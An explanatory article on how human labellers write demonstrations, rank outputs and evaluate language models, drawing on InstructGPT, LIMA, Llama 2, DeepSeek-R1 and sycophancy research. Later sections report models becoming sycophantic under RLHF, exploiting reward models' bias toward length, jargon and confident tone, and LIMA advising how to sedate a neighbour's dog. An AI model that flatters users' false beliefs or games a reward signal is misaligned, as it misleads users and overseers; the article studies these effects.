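# Human labellers in the demonstration, preference and evaluation stages of language model training

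## How do human labellers enter the training of a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, the prompt, and responds with more text, the output. Developers build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, most of it from the internet, and the model acquires most of its knowledge and skill. In the second, called finetuning or post-training, they train it further to answer questions and carry out requests.

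People take part directly in the second phase. A labeller, also called an annotator, rater, contractor or crowdworker, is someone a developer pays or recruits to write, compare or judge text for a model. Labellers write answers for the model to imitate, compare outputs so that developers can train the model towards the ones people prefer, and judge the finished model. Labellers did all three jobs for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a family of models from January 2022, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each job in detail. Commercial systems use proprietary datasets, as O'Connor (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Instructions and Alignment*, which is one reason this 2022 paper is still a useful guide.

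### Why a pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Early GPT models handled plain requests badly. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, one returned "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When prompted to translate "The small dog" into French, it returned "The small dog crossed the road." O'Connor reproduces both examples from a draft chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025).

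Both outputs are consistent with pretraining, which favours likely continuations. On a web page, a request to explain something to a child may well appear in a list of similar requests, so another request is a reasonable guess at what comes next. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation of GPT-3's behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." Ouyang and colleagues call the objective of predicting web text misaligned because it differs from the objective of doing what a user wants, helpfully and safely.

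Users could often get the behaviour they wanted from GPT-3 by writing the prompt as a pattern to continue, for instance by placing a few solved examples before the real question (few-shot prompting), so missing knowledge was not the main problem. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes finetuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The amount of computation is at least consistent with this view. Supervised finetuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

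### One prompt through the sequence

In supervised finetuning, a labeller reads the prompt, works out what the user probably wants and writes an answer, which researchers call a demonstration. For the moon-landing request, the demonstration in Bunescu's slides *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent* begins "Some people went". The model is then trained to predict the next word, as in pretraining, but the words it must predict are those of the labeller's answer. After thousands of such examples, the model is much more likely to respond to a request with an answer than with another request.

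The supervised model can produce many different outputs for the same prompt, because each word involves an element of chance. Suppose that it produces four (these are invented):

- A tells the child that astronauts flew to the moon in a rocket and walked about on it.
- B is an accurate paragraph on orbital mechanics.
- C states only that the moon goes round the earth.
- D is a request to explain gravity.

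A labeller ranking four outputs might put A first and B second, and leave C and D tied at the bottom. Every pair without a tie yields a preference label, a record that a labeller judged one output better than another for the same prompt. Four outputs make six pairs, so this ranking would yield five labels, since OpenAI dropped ties. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and nine outputs make 36 pairs, so a single ranking could yield up to 36 labels.

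OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters. The reward model is trained to score the preferred output in each pair higher than the other, and it can then score outputs that no labeller has seen.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI added a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model, because optimising too hard for an imperfect score can produce outputs that score well but aren't good. Training ran for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt would have come up about eight times on average. Labellers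 didn't review the outputs during this training, and their judgement entered only through the reward model. Developers can then collect new rankings of the improved model's outputs and repeat the process, although in this project most of the comparisons came from the supervised models.

The rankings, the reward model and the reinforcement learning make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function that a designer specifies in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this often goes wrong because success is hard to define formally and a learning system may exploit gaps in the definition. For example, nobody can write a formula for a good explanation for a six-year-old, though people can recognise one. The survey traces the modern method to two independent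 2011 papers on learning from preferences. Researchers applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, and then to narrow language tasks such as summarisation, before OpenAI used it on the broad mix of requests its customers sent.

Developers now have other ways to supply the training signal in the middle of the sequence. A post-training lecture from Georgia Tech covers three of them alongside supervised finetuning and RLHF. Direct preference optimisation trains on preference labels without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does the comparing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check provides the score, for example by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. The last two methods reduce the amount of labelling people do for training, but they don't settle who should judge the finished model.

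The final stage is human evaluation. OpenAI took its test prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training, so the moon-landing request could be included only if one of those customers had also sent it. Labellers saw outputs from several models, rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction and whether it made up facts, and ranked the outputs against one another. InstructGPT's answer to the moon-landing request, as printed by Axios, starts "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

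Researchers use such comparisons to compute a win rate, the share of comparisons in which labellers prefer one model's output to another's. A rate of 50% means that labellers prefer each model equally often. Labellers preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), but the figure fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows what the model was compared with. It also depends on the set of prompts and the group of labellers.

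### The prompts and the people

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, using a screening test to help choose them. The same team produced the demonstrations and rankings and carried out the main evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues report the following numbers of prompts for each stage.

| Stage | Prompts | From labellers | From customers | What labellers did with them |
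|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |
| Evaluation (test set) | 3,196 | 0 | 3,196 | Rated and ranked outputs |

The first three rows count training prompts only; OpenAI set further prompts aside for checks during development.

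Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts in the first row because customers seldom sent GPT-3 straightforward instructions, so OpenAI had few real ones to learn from. Some of the labellers' prompts were arbitrary tasks, for which the only requirement was variety. Others consisted of an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to give the sentiment of a tweet followed by tweets and their correct labels. A third group was based on the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's service. Customers received the first model from this work in early 2021 and began to send it instructions. Those requests make up most of the second row and all of the third.

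The labellers therefore influenced what the model was trained on as well as how it answered, most heavily at the start. The figure of 11,295 overstates how much separate writing they did. When a labeller supplied one instruction with several worked examples, OpenAI built multiple training items from it by choosing different subsets of the examples. The second row understates the amount of data because it counts prompts, and each ranking contains many pairs. There are about ten times as many pairs as prompts.

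OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the data. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, and the customers' prompts determined which tasks were most common. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data, and classification only 3.5%.

### Changing the model and measuring it

Labellers change a language model when they write demonstrations and when they rank outputs for the reward model, but their evaluations only measure it. InstructGPT would have been the same model if OpenAI had thrown away its evaluation results, but not if it had trained without the demonstrations or the rankings.

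Training and evaluation judgements differ in how researchers use them. A labeller might not notice the difference, because ranking five outputs for the reward model is nearly the same task as ranking five for the final evaluation. But mistakes have different consequences. If labellers favour long answers too much when they rank for training, the model learns to write long answers, whereas the same bias in evaluation makes the model's reported quality wrong without changing the model. Evaluation can also influence later models indirectly, when a developer uses the results to decide how to train the next version.

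### How far labellers agree

For both uses, it matters whether another labeller would have given the same judgement. Agreement is how often two labellers, or a labeller and a researcher, judge the same item alike. It measures consistency but doesn't guarantee correctness, since two people with the same misconception will agree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier project on summarisation in which researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most of the data has no second judgement to compare with the first.

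A raw percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement would arise by luck. Two people who choose between two outputs by tossing coins will agree half the time. The usual correction subtracts the chance rate and divides by the most that the labellers could have gained over it:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A corrected score of 0 means labellers agree no more often than they would by guessing, and 1 means they always agree. In an invented example, labellers agree on 73% of two-way choices, with no ties allowed and both options equally likely, so the corrected score is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. If they agree on 60% of four-way choices, where random guesses would match a quarter of the time, it is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. Agreement is about equally good in both cases, although the raw figures differ by 13 percentage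 points.

Chance agreement is higher when one option is much more common than the other. Suppose that two labellers check outputs for violent content and each answers "no" 95% of the time. If they guessed at those rates, they would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, probably the best-known statistic that corrects for chance agreement, estimates it from how often each labeller uses each option. In this example, 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

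Ties also affect the correction for chance. OpenAI's interface encouraged labellers to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, which gave them a third option, so the 0.46 above should not be read as a corrected score for InstructGPT, even though 72.6% is close to 73%. If two labellers each called a tie a fifth of the time and divided their other choices evenly, chance agreement would be 0.36 (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²), and the same 73% would correct to 0.58.

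## What does a written demonstration teach a model?

A demonstration teaches a model to give a higher probability to the words that one labeller wrote in response to one prompt. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the labeller's answer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, given the prompt and the answer so far. Supervised finetuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

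loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the labeller's answer. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The prompt's tokens can be left out of the loss. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), a paper on Meta's chat models of that name, set the loss on them to zero, so the models learned to write answers rather than prompts.

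The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. If the labeller gives a wrong date or leaves out a warning, training makes the model more likely to do the same. The model also learns answer length from the demonstration, because the marker that ends an answer is one of the tokens it is trained to predict.

The loss also doesn't distinguish bad alternatives from acceptable ones. Suppose a labeller writes that astronauts went to the moon in a "rocket". The model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Each training step pushes up the score of "rocket" and pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If "spacecraft" has a probability of 0.3 and "submarine" has a probability of 0.001, the push against "spacecraft" is 300 times as strong, even though only "submarine" is wrong.

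The loss on unseen demonstrations is a poor guide to quality, since a model can answer well in words the labeller didn't choose. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on InstructGPT's demonstrations 16 times over. The loss on unseen demonstrations got worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved labellers' ratings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in *LIMA* and chose when to stop training by reading the model's answers to 50 prompts.

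### When two labellers answer differently

Take an invented prompt, "How long should I boil an egg?" One labeller writes "Seven minutes." Another writes "It depends on how firm you like the yolk", and then gives a time for each kind. Let q be the probability that the model starts with "Seven", and suppose it otherwise starts with "It". The average loss on the first token is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

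which is lowest, at 0.69, when q is one half. A model that almost always copied the first labeller, with q at 0.99, would have a loss of 2.31. Training therefore favours a model that gives the short answer half the time and the long answer the other half. It doesn't produce an answer of medium length, and nothing in the data indicates which users would prefer which answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state the general rule. If k writers are equally likely to answer any prompt, and the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern, the distribution with the lowest loss is the average of the writers' own distributions:

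f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

If a careless labeller writes a tenth of the answers, roughly a tenth of the model's outputs will resemble that labeller's work. Touvron and colleagues at Meta report that even proficient labellers wrote in very different ways, and that the model learned this variety along with the poor answers.

### What the writer has to supply

To write a good demonstration, a labeller has to know the subject, write well and work out what the user wanted. OpenAI told its labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. But they could infer a customer's intent only from the text of the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers' reading could differ from what the customer meant. If a labeller misreads a prompt in a plausible way, the resulting demonstration enters the training data as a correct answer.

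A good writer may not know enough about the subject. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how the AI developer Anthropic hired writers on Upwork, based on their previous work and good reviews, to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. In one conversation, the person asks for everything the assistant knows about fracking. The writer has the assistant admit that it doesn't know exactly how fracking works and then give a statistic about accidents that Bai and colleagues call arguably misleading. Anthropic collected these conversations to test its models, but if it had used this one as a demonstration, it would have taught a model to claim ignorance of a subject that its pretraining data probably included a good deal about.

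For the test, the researchers removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had two models write 17 replies each. One model was trained to be helpful and harmless, the other only to be helpful. From each model's replies, the researchers kept the one with the median reward model score. Crowdworkers then ranked these two replies against the writer's original. They preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's reply to the writer's 51% of the time.

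Bai and colleagues advise caution about this near-tie. Many of the writers' questions were easy, and the researchers thought they could come up with many on which people would do better. Some of the models' mistakes, such as one in an answer about the origin of the word "gaol", were too subtle for most readers to catch without a reference book. Both models had gone through RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how far demonstrations alone would have taken them. It does suggest that hired writers' answers to everyday questions are fairly easy to match, at least when crowdworkers are the judges.

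### How many demonstrations, and how good

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 finetuned on their labellers' demonstrations with two versions finetuned on about a million examples each from the public collections FLAN and T0, which turn standard language-processing tasks into instructions. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's outputs to the demonstration model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8% of the time. Public collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Having nearly eighty times as many examples as OpenAI had demonstration prompts didn't make up for the wrong mix of tasks. However, the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which gave an advantage to the model trained on that kind of request.

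Zhou and colleagues finetuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 demonstrations and used no preference labels. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Another 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a creative-writing forum on Reddit and 50 from an existing dataset. Most of the demonstrations were therefore things people had published for other readers. The researchers wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, very long or in the first person.

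Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts and judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. The rival answers date from April 2023. Even so, it was a strong result for 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explain it with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that finetuning teaches it which format to use with people.

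Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model tested which properties of the examples improved its answers, which ChatGPT graded from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, and its varied questions produced better results than wikiHow's uniform how-to questions. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference, but this result covers only examples from Stack Exchange, and more from the same source may have added little new.

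Gaps in the 1,000 examples showed in the model's behaviour. None of the examples was a multi-turn conversation, and in test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests. LIMA told one user how to sedate a neighbour's barking dog, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

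Meta reached a similar view of quality while building a product-scale system. It set aside millions of examples from outside sources and used a smaller number commissioned from vendors, whose labellers wrote both the prompt and the answer. Quality still varied, and data from different vendors led to markedly different models. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. Its researchers had compared 180 human answers with the finetuned model's and found that the model's were often just as good, so paying for more demonstrations seemed to offer little.

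The company moved its effort to comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration. Touvron and colleagues give cost and speed as reasons, and argue that people are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one, and can judge answers better than any they could write themselves. The developer's own staff checked 180 answers, which is thin evidence for such a large change of plan, though the result agrees with what Anthropic found with its hired writers.

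### Does the writer's skill cap the model?

Touvron and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model trained on demonstrations is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions. If a model reproduces the average of its writers' distributions, the average quality of its outputs equals the average of the writers' quality, which can't exceed that of the best writer.

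The proof assumes that outputs are drawn at random from everything the model has learned. Developers can instead lower a setting called temperature, which makes the model output its most probable option nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues show that this works like a majority vote among the labellers. Suppose ten labellers are each right 70% of the time, and a different three are wrong on each question. Random sampling gives the right answer 70% of the time, but the most common answer is always right, so a model at low temperature is more accurate than any one of the labellers.

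The researchers tested this on chess by training small models on human games. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when sampled at a very low temperature. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat its sources, which the researchers link to less diversity in the data. Voting depends on people making different mistakes. If seven of the ten labellers share a misconception, random sampling still gives the right answer 30% of the time, but the low-temperature model never does.

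It is also less clear what a majority vote would mean for long answers than for chess moves, because chess has a limited number of legal moves, while two good essays may hardly share a sentence. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cancelling of errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". The paper's evidence comes from simulated experts, so it also doesn't settle whether a model can outperform the human labellers it learns from.

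Pretraining gives a simpler reason to doubt a strict cap. The model was trained on far more text than any labeller has read, and a demonstration on one subject can change how it answers questions on others. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 of LIMA's answers to prompts unlike anything in its 1,000 training examples and rated 45% excellent, though 20% failed. The cap is most plausible for skills the model didn't learn in pretraining and for features the demonstrations share, such as a common error or a step that every writer leaves out.

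### Demonstrations that models write

Once a finetuned model writes about as well as its labellers, developers can have models write most of the demonstrations. *ALMA* (2024) started with a pretrained Llama 3 model, about 5,000 existing demonstrations and about 4,000 judgements of answers. The model generated the rest of its training data, and the paper reports that the resulting model performed close to Meta's finetuned version of Llama 3.

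The Chinese developer DeepSeek also tried leaving demonstrations out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, argue that human solutions often lack steps a model could usefully learn, such as checking a result or reconsidering an approach. They trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using scores from automatic checks. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score.

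However, R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, and used demonstrations at two points in its training. The scores below are percentages on tests of following explicit instructions (IF-Eval), competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Latest stage of training | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
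|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, no demonstrations | 46.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of demonstrations | 71.7 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 83.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

Comparing R1-Zero with R1-Dev2 is the fairest test of the first demonstrations, because both models had reinforcement learning on reasoning but only R1-Dev2 had demonstrations before it. R1-Dev2 was 25 points better at following instructions, but about 4 points worse at mathematics and 5 points worse at science. The demonstrations may not have caused the whole loss, because DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Dev2 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance. These results fit the idea that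 demonstrations mainly teach a model how to present an answer. They fit less well with the idea that a thousand examples are enough, since Guo and colleagues attribute R1-Dev1's weak reasoning to the small number of demonstrations.

People still shaped R1's first demonstrations. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results. For the later set, DeepSeek had a partly trained model answer each reasoning question several times and kept only the answers that were correct, readable and didn't mix languages, which left about 600,000 examples. The mathematical examples in the final dataset average about 6,100 tokens each and total about 2.4 billion, far more than a team of labellers could reasonably write.

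The filter works only for some tasks, and even there it can pass faulty reasoning that reaches a correct final answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. For writing, translation and factual questions, the company reused part of an earlier model's finetuning data, which supplied much of another 200,000 or so examples. Guo and colleagues say they still use human annotation to create training examples where no reliable automatic reward exists. Human work on demonstrations has therefore lasted longest in tasks where nobody can write a simple test for a good answer.

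R1-Zero's training was also not entirely free of demonstrations. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add those answers on purpose, but the model could still have learned from them what an assistant's answer looks like.

### Labellers who submit a model's text as their own

Developers can also collect model-written demonstrations without knowing it. Labellers often earn more by working faster, and a chatbot can draft an answer in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured how many workers used language models on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked workers to summarise abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier trained to recognise model-written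 text. They estimate that between 33% and 46% of the workers used a language model.

That figure comes from one summarising task in 2023, and chatbots summarise easily. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear how far the estimate extends to tasks that suit language models less well. Labellers whom a developer screens and supervises closely may also behave differently from anonymous crowdworkers. The estimate is still high enough that a developer can't assume a person wrote the text it paid for.

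The harm from undisclosed chatbot use depends on what the developer wanted from the labeller. DeepSeek knew which model had written its examples and could discard the wrong answers. A developer that unknowingly buys a chatbot's text may pay an expert's rate without getting the expert's knowledge, and any mistakes the chatbot makes regularly will recur across the work of many labellers, where a majority vote can't remove them. Undisclosed use would also spoil a comparison like Anthropic's, which was meant to show how the model measured up to human writers.

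## What does ranking outputs add to demonstrations?

A demonstration gives the model one good answer to imitate, while a ranking shows which of the model's own answers are better. When a labeller wrote that astronauts went to the moon in a "rocket", supervised finetuning lowered the probability of both "spacecraft" and "submarine". A labeller who ranks three outputs containing these words can rank "rocket" and "spacecraft" equally and put "submarine" last, so training penalises only the wrong answer.

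Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on rankings as well as demonstrations. Labellers preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone 73.4% of the time (±2 points). In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found a smaller gain with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already finetuned on 10,000 demonstrations. Comparisons on another 10,000 prompts, followed by reinforcement learning, raised its win rate against OpenAI's DaVinci003 from 44% to 55%. Both projects added comparisons to the demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

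### When judging is easier than writing

Meta moved its effort from demonstrations to comparisons partly because its researchers thought people could judge answers that were better than any they could write. That is plausible when an answer contains most of what a labeller needs to judge it. Someone who can't write a limerick can usually hear whether one scans, and someone who has forgotten how to write a spreadsheet formula can test one and see whether the total is right.

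Ranking outputs adds less to demonstrations when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed persuasively. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was harder than ordinary labelling, because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each false answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. But reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, so labellers may well see such answers in later rounds of comparison.

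### From a ranking to a score

A ranking of K outputs without ties yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs are far from independent, because the eight pairs of neighbours imply the other 28 and each output appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It learned the particular outputs too closely and predicted choices between new ones less well. They therefore treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the reward model had to process each output only once.

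To predict a labeller's choice between outputs A and B, the reward model's two scores go into a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log P(labeller's actual choice)

Suppose the reward model scores the answer about astronauts in a rocket at 1.2 and the paragraph on orbital mechanics at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a probability of 0.69 that a labeller prefers the astronaut answer. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller prefers the paragraph, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way about twice as hard. OpenAI averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine outputs didn't count for more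 than a ranking of four.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss, and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose one by shifting all the scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. This doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would fit the comparisons equally well, however many a developer collects.

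### What a preference label leaves out

A labeller who picks the better written of two false answers produces the same label as one who picks an excellent answer over a good one. The label doesn't record that both answers were bad, how much better the winner was, or that the labeller was judging the prose. Developers can ask labellers for more detail, but each output then takes longer to label.

| Format | What the labeller records | What can still go missing |
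|---|---|---|
| Pair | The better of two outputs | The reason, the size of the difference, whether either output is good |
| Ranking | The order of several outputs | The same, though one reading of the prompt yields many pairs |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | The overall level of each output | The reason, and whether two labellers mean the same by a 5 |
| Separate ratings | The level of each quality, or whether an error is present | How much each quality should count |
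| Written reasons | The labeller's explanation | Influences the labeller didn't notice |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings alone, but a developer can also combine side-by-side comparison with individual scores. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers two outputs at a time and asked them to score each one separately, because earlier research had found that people agree most when they rate several outputs side by side.

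One study tested what an overall quality score reflects. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error in the same outputs. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source text lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on such scores would penalise refusals more than falsehoods.

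Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because people find it hard to judge one quality without being influenced by another. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the same models had written for different prompts. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad first impression had probably influenced the rest of their judgement. The researchers also doubt that written justifications would fully reveal such biases.

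### How a small bias can become a large habit

Supervised finetuning roughly reproduces the proportions in its data. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever the reward model scores highly, and this can change the proportions a great deal. With a penalty for moving away from the supervised model, the ideal result of the search is

new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

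where β is the weight of the penalty. In an invented example, a user states a mistaken belief, and the supervised model agrees with it half the time and corrects it half the time. Labellers have a slight weakness for agreement and prefer it in 55% of comparisons. A reward model that matches their choices scores agreement 0.20 higher. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the trained model agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction.

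Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general condition under which RLHF increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. It does so when agreeing outputs have higher scores than correcting ones, with the highest scores counting for more as the optimisation gets stronger. The size of the change also depends on how often the supervised model already agrees, and is small if it almost never does.

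Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. Optimising for human preferences can therefore make a model more truthful on most prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority.

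### Length and confident tone

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a consistent but modest bias among labellers towards longer answers, with chosen answers slightly longer than rejected ones on average. Reward models can depend on features such as length more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest of the answer much the same. They tested five features with 100 questions each, and three people judged every pair. On average, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

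The reward models had probably learned this from small imbalances in their training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5%. People in the experiment also liked lists, so the reward models' scores mostly matched human choices there, but for jargon and vagueness the scores conflicted with the human majority more than half the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was rejected, the overall rate of conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

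Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token it wrote. Its answers got shorter, but they also sounded more confident, and fewer of its answers to open trivia questions were correct. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The model's score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that score would have considered the fix a success. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

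Confident tone is a more serious problem than length because it can hide errors. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and had crowdworkers judge 1,500 outputs. The researchers also checked a subset themselves, with 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more.

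Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings. This doesn't establish which caused the other, since a good answer may also come across as more assertive. They have only preliminary evidence that training with RLHF makes a model more assertive. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

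### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested whether labellers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the labellers' choice. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but labellers also favoured truthful answers.

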